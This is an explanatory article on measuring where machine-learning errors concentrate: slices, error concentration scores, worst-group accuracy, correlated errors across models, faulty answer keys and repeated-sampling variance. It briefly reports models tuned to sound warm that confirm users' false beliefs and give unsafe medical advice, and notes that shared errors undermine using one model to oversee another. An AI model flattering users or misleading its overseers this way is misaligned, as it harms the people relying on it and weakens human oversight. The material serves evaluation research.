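# Why model errors concentrate in identifiable regions, and what average error rates miss

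## Error rates, slices and the question of where errors fall

A machine-learning model is trained on examples to compute an output from an input, such as a diagnosis from a chest X-ray or a paragraph of text from a question typed into a chatbot. Developers usually report its mistakes as a single figure, the headline error rate, which is the share of all test cases the model gets wrong. A model with a low headline error rate may make mistakes at a similar rate on every kind of input, or it may be wrong much of the time on a few kinds.

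### Training, testing and deployment

The training set is the collection of examples used to fit the model's parameters. The test set is a separate collection with known right answers, which developers keep out of training and use to estimate how the model will do on new inputs. Deployment is the use of the finished model on real inputs, which usually come without known answers. The European Commission's page on *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act similarly defines training data as data for fitting a system's learnable parameters, and testing data as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

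Keeping test examples separate from training examples matters because a large model often fits its training examples almost perfectly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), a paper on finding groups of inputs where models fail, uses examples from outside the training set because the few mistakes left on training examples carry little information about performance elsewhere. This separation is hard to maintain for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they train on huge crawls of the web. Testers neither know nor control how much of the training data resembles the test, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

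According to the same essay, when researchers move a group of older image models from one test set to another, the ranking of the models mostly stays the same, but their accuracy changes, even when the two test sets are similar. An error rate therefore describes how a model does on a particular set of inputs, and it may not hold for another set.

### The headline rate as a weighted average

Suppose someone sorts all possible inputs into kinds that do not overlap. Write *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the share of inputs that belong to each kind, and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on for the error rate within each kind. The headline error rate is then

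*e* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

Each *e* on the right is a conditional error rate, the error rate among inputs of one kind. Its weight limits how much that kind can add to the headline rate. A kind of input that makes up 1% of the total can add at most one percentage point, even if the model gets every case wrong.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, give an everyday case. They took ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, and checked how well it could tell cars from other objects in 50,000 photographs. It made 155 mistakes, a headline error rate of 0.31%. Yet no setting of the model's decision threshold allowed it to find more than 85% of the cars while also keeping more than 85% of its "car" verdicts correct. Both things can be true because cars are a small part of the collection, and the thousands of photographs that look nothing like a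 car dominate the average. (A few of the 155 may not have been the model's mistakes at all, since several photographs of cars seem to carry the wrong label.)

The same researchers also produced a gap on purpose. They selected a training set of celebrity photographs in which eyeglasses and neckties tended to appear together, with a correlation of 0.8, and trained a model to detect neckties. Among people without a necktie, the model was right 99.1% of the time overall, but only 51.9% of the time when the person wore eyeglasses. Because the training set was deliberately skewed, this result illustrates what can happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

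### Regions and slices

A region is any subset of the possible inputs, and a slice is a region that someone can describe or that a test applied to the input can recognise. *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, from the Stanford AI Lab, explains a slice as a set of examples with a common characteristic, such as photographs of vintage cars. In its medical example, some models for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays respond to the chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet. "X-rays without a chest drain" is a slice that is easy to describe, although many X-ray collections have no record of which images show a drain.

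The claim that a model's errors concentrate in a region is informative only if someone can identify the region without first knowing which answers were wrong. Otherwise, the claim is trivially true of any model that gives fixed answers, because the set of inputs it gets wrong is itself a region with a 100% error rate.

The car classifier's results include both kinds of group. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran an automated search over them and found groups of photographs that they could name: car interiors, cars off the road, vintage trucks, racecars and police vehicles. They also found a group whose members seemed to have nothing in common. That group is a region but not a slice, because no one could describe what united it and because the program had sorted the photographs partly by their correct labels, which a user would not have for a new photograph.

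Researchers treat a slice as a problem when a model does worse on it by a chosen margin, but they measure that margin against different baselines. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, the technical paper behind the demonstrations above, compare performance inside the slice with performance outside it, and in their experiments with trained models they require a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* instead compares the slice with the whole population, including the slice. The choice hardly matters for a slice that holds 4% of inputs, but when a slice holds half of them, comparing it with the whole population halves the gap, because the slice lowers the overall average.

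### Answers that vary from one try to the next

So far each input has counted as either right or wrong, which is adequate for a classifier that always returns the same output for the same image. A language model normally builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. It can therefore answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Each input then has an error probability between 0 and 1, which is the share of answers that would be wrong if someone asked the same question a very large number of times.

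Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes a language model's score on question *i* as *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + εᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the average score the model would get on that question over many tries and εᵢ is the random deviation from that average on one try. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the question's error probability is 1 − *x*ᵢ, and the headline error rate estimates the average of these probabilities over all the questions that could have been in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the same idea to harmful behaviour. Each query has some probability between 0 and 1 of producing dangerous instructions, although any single output either contains them or doesn't.

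Some models' answers vary much more between runs than others'. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a model called JEV answered the same 1,273 questions three times. Its accuracy was nearly constant, at 88.30%, 87.98% and 88.14%, but its choice of answer changed at least once on 24 questions. Several other models picked identical answers every time, and the least stable one gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.30% of questions. Overall accuracy can therefore stay steady while individual answers change. The consequences are worse for safety failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that repeatedly sampling a fixed prompt exposed failures that one to three tries would not reliably reveal.

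Error probabilities also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting chosen by the operator that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Miller considers a hypothetical true/false test in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. At the ordinary temperature, the error rate is one third. At zero, the model always answers a question correctly if its chance of doing so was better than even, and always answers the others incorrectly, so the error rate drops to one quarter. All the errors now fall on that quarter of the questions, whereas before almost every question had some chance of a wrong answer.

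### Two models with the same error rate

Consider two models, A and B, each with a headline error rate of 2%. Model A errs on 2% of every kind of input. Model B errs on 40% of the inputs in one slice, which makes up 4% of the total, and on about 0.4% of everything else. In a test of 10,000 cases with the expected mix, the errors would fall like this:

| | Cases | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
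|---|---|---|---|
| In the slice | 400 | 8 (2%) | 160 (40%) |
| Elsewhere | 9,600 | 192 (2%) | 40 (about 0.4%) |
| All cases | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

The average error rate doesn't distinguish the two models, and neither does the usual margin of error. For answers that count as right or wrong, Miller's formula for the standard error uses only the average score and the number of questions, so both models would have an error rate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.3 percentage points. A larger test would shrink the margin equally for both.

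The two models are quite different in practice. Suppose a hospital can recognise the slice and passes those 400 cases to a doctor. Model B then makes 40 errors on the remaining cases, while model A makes 192, so the doctor's review prevents very few of model A's errors. If the hospital does not know that the slice exists, model B looks worse, at least for patients in the slice.

Tests of real language models show a similar pattern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, describes a study of models that developers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming users' false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about the same on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

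### Three questions

Error concentration is the degree to which a small share of inputs accounts for a large share of errors. For model B, 4% of inputs account for 80% of errors. Models A and B are hypothetical, and a real model could fall between them or outside that range. There is reason to expect big differences between models. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) studies a related subject, recurring mistakes in what models write. It derives simple rules that each catch one such mistake in TypeScript code. Three rules caught 75.2% of the faulty programs from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the top three for Gemma3-12B caught none. These are patterns in outputs, which need not correspond to any slice of inputs.

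Errors may concentrate partly because the training objective is itself an average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes to this objective the tendency of language models to produce very bad outputs on a small subset of rare inputs. Better performance on inputs that hardly ever occur does little to lower the average loss. But the chest drains suggest that rarity is probably not the only cause, and human intuitions about difficulty are a poor guide to where errors fall. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that a system may do well on a hard task and fail on one that seems easier.

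Jones and colleagues give two reasons why a failure may stay hidden until deployment. The first is distribution shift, where the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in training or testing. Under such a shift, model A's error rate would stay at 2%, while model B's would rise or fall with the size of its slice. The second is scale, since a test typically has hundreds or thousands of queries and a widely used language model receives billions a day. Tail risk is the probability and severity of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Such a failure may be rare because the inputs that trigger it are rare, or because an ordinary input triggers it only once in very many tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests have mostly focused on the inputs.

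If the probability of a failure is far below 1 in *n*, a random sample of *n* inputs will almost always contain no failures. According to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), such a result cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Angell and colleagues consider a harmful output with a probability of one in a million per query. A model that answers a million queries a day would produce one a day on average, but a test of 10,000 queries would miss it 99 times out of 100.

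## Measuring how concentrated errors are

Measuring error concentration requires a way to order or group the inputs. The order should not depend on which answers were wrong, because ranking slices after seeing their errors will turn up some bad ones by chance alone. *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts* (Weiss and Hirsh, 2000) proposed a score for classifiers made of rules, where the rules supply the order.

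### The error concentration score

The score applies to decision trees and rule sets. A decision tree applies a series of tests to each input until the input reaches a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction. Each leaf works like a rule, and the whole tree like a list of rules joined by "or". Logicians call such a list a disjunction, so Weiss and Hirsh call each leaf or rule a disjunct. A disjunct's size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly.

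Computing the score starts with counting the test cases that the smallest disjuncts get right and wrong, then adds the next smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each step gives a point on a plot. Its horizontal position is the share of all correctly classified test cases covered so far, and its height is the share of all errors covered so far. The points form a curve from the bottom left corner of a square to the top right. If errors are spread evenly, the curve follows the diagonal, since the disjuncts that hold 10% of the correct cases also hold 10% of the errors. If errors are concentrated in the small disjuncts, the curve rises above the diagonal.

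The error concentration score, or EC, is the fraction of the area above the diagonal that lies under the curve. Where *A* is the whole area under the curve in a square with sides of length 1,

EC = (*A* − ½) / ½ = 2*A* − 1

The score is +1 if the smallest disjuncts contain every error and no correct case, 0 if errors are spread evenly, and −1 if the largest disjuncts contain every error and no correct case. *A* is the probability that a randomly chosen error comes from a smaller disjunct than a randomly chosen correct answer, counting ties as half.

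Weiss's 2010 study, *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, illustrates the score with the Vote data set, which contains 435 records of how members of the US Congress voted. The task is to predict each member's party. Weiss used C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, to build a tree from nine tenths of the records and classify the remaining tenth. Weiss did this ten times, holding back a different tenth each time, and averaged the results.

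The error rate was 6.9%. Of the tree's roughly 50 leaves, 45 had a size below ten. Leaves of size 0 to 4 covered only 5.1% of the correctly classified test cases but 73% of the errors. About one test case in ten therefore fell in these leaves, and about half of those were misclassified, compared with about 2% of cases elsewhere. (A leaf can have size 0 because C4.5 makes a branch for every possible answer to a question, including answers that don't occur in the training examples.) The largest leaf, which covered 23% of the training examples, made no errors. The EC score was 0.848, so an error came from a smaller leaf than a correct answer about 92% of the time.

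The same calculation works for groups other than leaves. For the two hypothetical models with a 2% error rate, the curve starts with the bad slice and then adds everything else. Model A then scores 0 and model B scores about 0.78.

### Thirty data sets

Weiss computed the score for C4.5 and Ripper, a program that learns sets of rules, on 30 data sets of 57 to 21,280 examples each. The scores ranged from 0.040 to 0.874 for C4.5 and from −0.018 to 0.898 for Ripper. Both programs had their ten highest scores on the same ten data sets.

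Classifiers with lower error rates tended to have more concentrated errors. Every classifier with an error rate below 12% had an EC score above 0.5. The classifiers with almost no concentration had high error rates. On a data set called market2, C4.5 was wrong 46.3% of the time and its EC score was 0.040, the lowest of the 30. More training data also made errors more concentrated. When Weiss raised the share of data used for training from 10% to 90%, C4.5's average error rate fell from 23.4% to 18.4%, and its average EC score rose from 0.347 to 0.471. Random mistakes in the training labels tended to make errors less concentrated.

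These results come from classifiers without pruning, a standard step that removes small leaves or rules and leaves their cases to larger ones. Weiss switched it off because it hides the effect under study, and then repeated the tests with it on:

| Average over 30 data sets | C4.5 | Ripper |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without pruning | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| Error rate with pruning | 17.5% | 16.9% |
| EC without pruning | 0.471 | 0.445 |
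| EC with pruning | 0.335 | 0.206 |

(The text of Weiss's study gives 0.375 for C4.5 with pruning, but the individual results average 0.335, which is also the figure in the 2000 paper.)

Pruning made the classifiers slightly more accurate and their errors less concentrated. After pruning, low error rates no longer went with high error concentration. On the ocr data set, the pruned C4.5 tree had an error rate of 2.7% but an EC score of only 0.348. Seven of the pruned Ripper classifiers had negative scores. Spreading the errors out was a disadvantage for anyone who could decline to classify the doubtful cases. When Weiss used only the largest leaves, enough to cover half of the training examples, the pruned trees were wrong 12.9% of the time and the unpruned trees 11.4%.

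It is uncertain how much of this carries over to neural networks, the kind of model behind modern image classifiers and chatbots. Weiss and Hirsh note that neural networks "do not have a notion of a disjunct", so their score does not apply as defined. They believed the score mainly reflects how many rare and how many general cases a task contains, and the agreement between C4.5 and Ripper supports that. But they conceded that a task with many rare cases when written as rules might not have them in another form, and the effect of pruning suggests that the learning method matters too. These results are a good reason to look for concentrated errors in an accurate neural network, but they cannot be used to predict how concentrated those errors will be.

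### Worst-group accuracy and the gap between slices

For neural networks, researchers usually compare accuracy across groups of inputs. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group in a fixed list where it performs worst. A related measure is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

Results from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, show what these measures add. They took questions from 15 older benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), corrected or removed the faulty ones, and counted the errors that leading models of early 2025 still made. Two of those models, OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting and xAI's Grok 2, did almost equally well on the 14 sets that use only text. Treating each set as a group gives this comparison:

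| | o3-mini (high) | Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 2,752 questions | 62 (2.3%) | 65 (2.4%) |
| Errors on the model's worst set | 35 of 164 (21.3%) | 15 of 195 (7.7%) |
| Worst-group accuracy | 78.7% | 92.3% |
| Share of all errors that fall in the worst set | 56% | 23% |

Both models had a perfect score on at least one set, so the gap between each model's best and worst sets equals its error rate on the worst one, which is 21.3% for o3-mini and 7.7% for Grok 2. More than half of o3-mini's errors came from one set of reading questions that made up 6% of all questions.

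Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the groups are chosen. o3-mini did poorly on only one of the three sets of reading questions. If all three had counted as one group, its worst-group accuracy would have been 92.8%, slightly better than Grok 2's. Grouping can also hide a weakness that affects only part of a group or is spread across several. The measure ignores size, so a group with a thousandth of the inputs counts as much as one with half of them. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. With 164 questions, the margin of error on o3-mini's 21.3% is about 6 points either way.

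The gap between slices has the same weaknesses, and a model can also narrow it by getting worse on its best slice. Neither measure includes the share of all errors that fall in the worst slice, which determines how many errors a user would avoid by sending that slice's cases to a person.

### Errors that different models share

Errors by models from different companies can also concentrate on the same inputs, which makes one model a poor check on another. When this happens, the cause probably lies partly in the inputs or in something all the models learned.

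Some overlap will occur by chance, and the usual correction for it is a measure called error consistency. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose each model misses 10 questions out of 100. By chance they would both be right on 81 and both wrong on 1, so *c*_exp is 0.82. If they actually miss 7 of the same questions, they are both right on 87 and both wrong on 7, so *c*_obs is 0.94 and *k* is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. A *k* of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

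Current models overlap a great deal on at least one test. *FinGREAT* (2026) compared 44 models on classifying 483 passages of financial text. The two best proprietary models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, were equally accurate, and 27 of the 43 passages that either got wrong defeated both. That means 35 errors each, where independent errors would have produced only two or three in common, and it gives a *k* of about 0.75. But only two passages defeated all 44 models, so a large enough collection of models would nearly always include one with the right answer. (Knowing which one to believe is another matter.)

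Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. This measure includes only questions that both models missed, so it cannot show how often two models miss the same question.

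More accurate models seem to make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found this even for models with different developers and designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. They used a version of error consistency that uses the probabilities a model gives to each answer and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

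There is some evidence the other way. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common sense. The weaker open-weight models' failures overlapped most, and those of the most able model, Claude Opus 4.7, were the least similar to the rest. The measure may partly explain this, because it divides the number of failures two models share by the number of questions that at least one of them failed. A model with few failures therefore cannot score high against one with many, even if all its failures are shared.

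A more serious challenge is that two models that both do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones will overlap more than chance even if they have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. After they adjusted for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had judged difficulty a minor factor because similarity rose only a little on harder questions, but that only checked their trend and did not remove the effect of difficulty from the overlap.

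The correction can hide errors that models share, as Jo and colleagues' own results show. It infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, because the true difficulty is unknown. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects look hard. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the excess agreement almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. On the Hugging Face data, they concluded that some shared structure remains, because models clustered by family and developer in a way that ability and subject did not explain.

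To test whether similar training has made models alike, researchers need to remove the effect of input difficulty from the overlap in their errors. The uncorrected overlap is the relevant figure for judging whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes, or whether errors gather on particular inputs.

Some apparent overlap between models' errors comes from the format of the test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 small models and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond general ability, the largest pattern followed the letter of the correct option. It depended mostly on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Little of the pattern remained when Ali reordered the options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right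 in every arrangement.

Forecasting tests can mislead in a similar way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. But two forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes.

### Wrong answer keys

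When many models are marked wrong on the same question, the answer key may be at fault. Vendrow and colleagues found a question in the SVAMP benchmark that begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and ends by asking how many bags there are. The answer key lists 2, so every model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong.

Wrong answer keys could explain part of the trend towards shared errors in better models. Suppose that a test's key is wrong on 5% of questions, and that two models each make genuine mistakes on 5% of questions, independently of each other. About 95% of the questions that both appear to miss will then be ones where the key is wrong, and on most of those the models will give the same answer because both are right. For weaker models, genuine mistakes make up much more of the errors they appear to share.

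Such flaws are common in some benchmarks and rare in others. To find them, Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. Faulty questions or keys accounted for 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K, both sets of school arithmetic problems, but 10% on a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to and 5% on a set of high-school mathematics problems. These are minimum figures, since the method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked instead for questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers across models. In nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it flagged had evident flaws.

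This difficulty grows as models approach a perfect score. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and the best agent solved 49. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems, one more than the best agent got wrong, had not fully specified their conventions. They set the grading key to accept the different choices the agents had made.

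Wrong answer keys explain much less for weaker models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. The models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction, with correlations between models of 0.60 to 0.69 after adjusting for a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key. Removing them changed the average error per question across models by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were not the main cause. But the models came within half an order of magnitude of the right answer on only 12% to 34% of questions, so they made too many genuine errors for a few wrong keys to matter much.

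The genuine errors that remained after the keys were corrected also fell into recognisable patterns. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models failed when asked which of two events in a passage happened second. They generated more questions of the same form, and three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) gave the earlier event more than 85% of the time, while some other models had no trouble. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. In one problem it correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses and then answered 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors.

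## Errors that repeat and errors that vary from try to try

A model that rounds 737 buses up to 738 may do so on every try or only on some. This is separate from whether its errors fall on the same kinds of input, because errors can be random from try to try and still all fall in one slice of inputs.

### Random errors in a single slice

Suppose a model gives wrong answers at random 30% of the time on one slice and never elsewhere. If the slice holds 5% of all inputs, the overall error rate is 1.5%. A test of 10,000 cases with the expected mix would contain 500 from the slice and produce about 150 errors. A second run would also produce about 150 errors, but only about 45 would be on questions the model missed the first time. Nobody could predict which questions in the slice the model will miss on a given run, but every error falls in the slice, and the error concentration score, with the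 slice placed first, is 0.96.

Another model might give the same wrong answer every time to 1.5% of questions, and those questions might share no recognisable feature that would make them a slice.

An operator could ask the model with random errors each question 21 times and take the most common answer, which would cut its error rate in the slice from 30% to under 3%. Repetition would not help the model with fixed errors, which needs a different remedy.

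Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The between-question part exists because some questions are harder than others, and the within-question part comes from chance differences between answers to the same question. For the model with random errors in one slice, the within-question part is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0105, or 71% of the total of 0.0148. That share would be 100% for a model that erred on 1.5% of tries at every question, and 0% for the model with fixed, scattered errors. Neither of those two models has a bad slice, so you cannot tell from the within-question share whether a model has one.

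### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Their study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It divides a model's error on each question as follows:

error = bias² + variance

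Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how far its individual answers scatter around that average. (Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead questioned the same fixed model repeatedly.) Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, with both summed over all questions *i*:

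error-incoherence = Σ varianceᵢ / Σ errorᵢ

A score of 0 means the model errs the same way every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency. A model can make fewer errors and still have a higher score, because the score depends only on the share of its error that comes from inconsistency.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as a model's attitude to being disconnected. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times.

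On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models wrote more reasoning or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. A larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged.

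A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one can, whichever model writes it. The correlation would still hold, but it would be a property of the questions. The experiments do not rule out this explanation.

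The results on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent. In a small survey that ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations, the ones some raters judged more intelligent were the ones other raters judged less coherent.

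*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objected that coherence held steady or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that the word "incoherence" suggests far more than a ratio of variance to error. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that incoherence had a complex relationship with model size but an "extremely robust" one with task length. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

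### The October 2026 re-measurement

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem in how the metric treats multiple-choice answers. The "average answer" in the main version is a geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each option. When each answer is a single letter, the calculation gives that letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter almost 0. The geometric mean of many such answers then falls almost entirely on the most common letter. If *m* is the share of answers that match the most common one and *g* is the share that are right, a question's error-incoherence is approximately

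(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*)

When the most common answer is the right one, *m* equals *g* and the score is 1, no matter how rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues ran the study's own code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question, and the fourth column below shows the resulting scores. The last column shows results for the same answers using the Brier score, a squared-error measure that Hägele and colleagues used as a check.

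| Right answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence (main version) | Error-incoherence (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine thus gets the highest possible incoherence score, while one that is wrong eight times out of nine scores 0.125, even though the two are equally steady from try to try. Switching to the Brier score removes some of the oddities but hardly changes the difference between the two models' scores.

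The same property can make error-incoherence rise with model size. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions out of 100 and is right 80% of the time on the other 60. It averages 52 errors per run and departs from its usual answer in 12 of them, so its error-incoherence is 12/52, or 0.23. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to 10 questions and is right 90% of the time on the other 90. It departs from its usual answer less often, averaging 9 times per run, but it makes only 19 errors, so its score is 9/19, or 0.47.

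Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data: the entropy (spread) of the answers, how often two answers to the same question disagree, how often an answer differs from the model's most common one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They also fell on GPQA.

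This is a strong objection to any claim that larger models behave less consistently. It does not refute the narrower claim that a larger share of their remaining error is inconsistent. In the example above, that share is larger for the larger model even though its behavior is no less consistent. The result on reasoning length holds up better. The score rose on the questions that made models reason longest, even though models were less accurate on those questions and lower accuracy tends to lower the score. The main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini also used probabilities that the models stated for each option, so the approximation for single letters does not apply to them directly.

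A model's answers can vary without any fault in the model, because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. To limit such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to have one clear reading and a clear-cut or high-stakes answer. They asked each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. The test detects only glaring contradictions, so a good result does not show that a model is consistent in general.

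### Errors that survive repetition

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted repeated errors directly. Whenever a model got a question wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original. They did this with nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on trivia and school-level science. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. The share of errors that repeat therefore grew with size, which agrees with what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions. (Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a higher setting would probably have broken up some of the repeated errors.)

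Checks that treat agreement between answers as a sign of truth fail on repeated errors. One such check, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of a model's answers differ. With Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it rated a varying error as more doubtful than a right answer 88% of the time, but it did so for repeated errors only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A second model may catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

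### What repeated attempts reveal

Running every question twice is enough to detect uneven difficulty. If every question had the same error probability *e*, a model that missed a question once would miss it again with probability *e*. The model with random errors in one slice would miss it again with probability 30%, 20 times its average error rate. In general, the expected share of questions missed on both tries is the square of the average error rate plus the variance in error probability between questions.

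AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, succeed much more reliably on some tasks than on others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts, and on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on all 20 attempts for about 0.03% of tasks.

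The table compares Qwen3.8-27B, another model from that study, with a small coding agent from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) and an agent that operates a computer from *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

| | Tries per task | Always succeeded | Mixed results | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding agent | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| Computer-use agent (Agent S3 with GPT-5) | 10 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
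| Qwen3.8-27B on business tasks | 20 | 11% | 78% | 11% |

A task tried more times is more likely to show mixed results, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, within-task variation made up only 34% of the coding agent's total variance, so its failures were mostly predictable from one run to the next. Qwen3.8-27B could do most of the business tasks some of the time, but few of them reliably.

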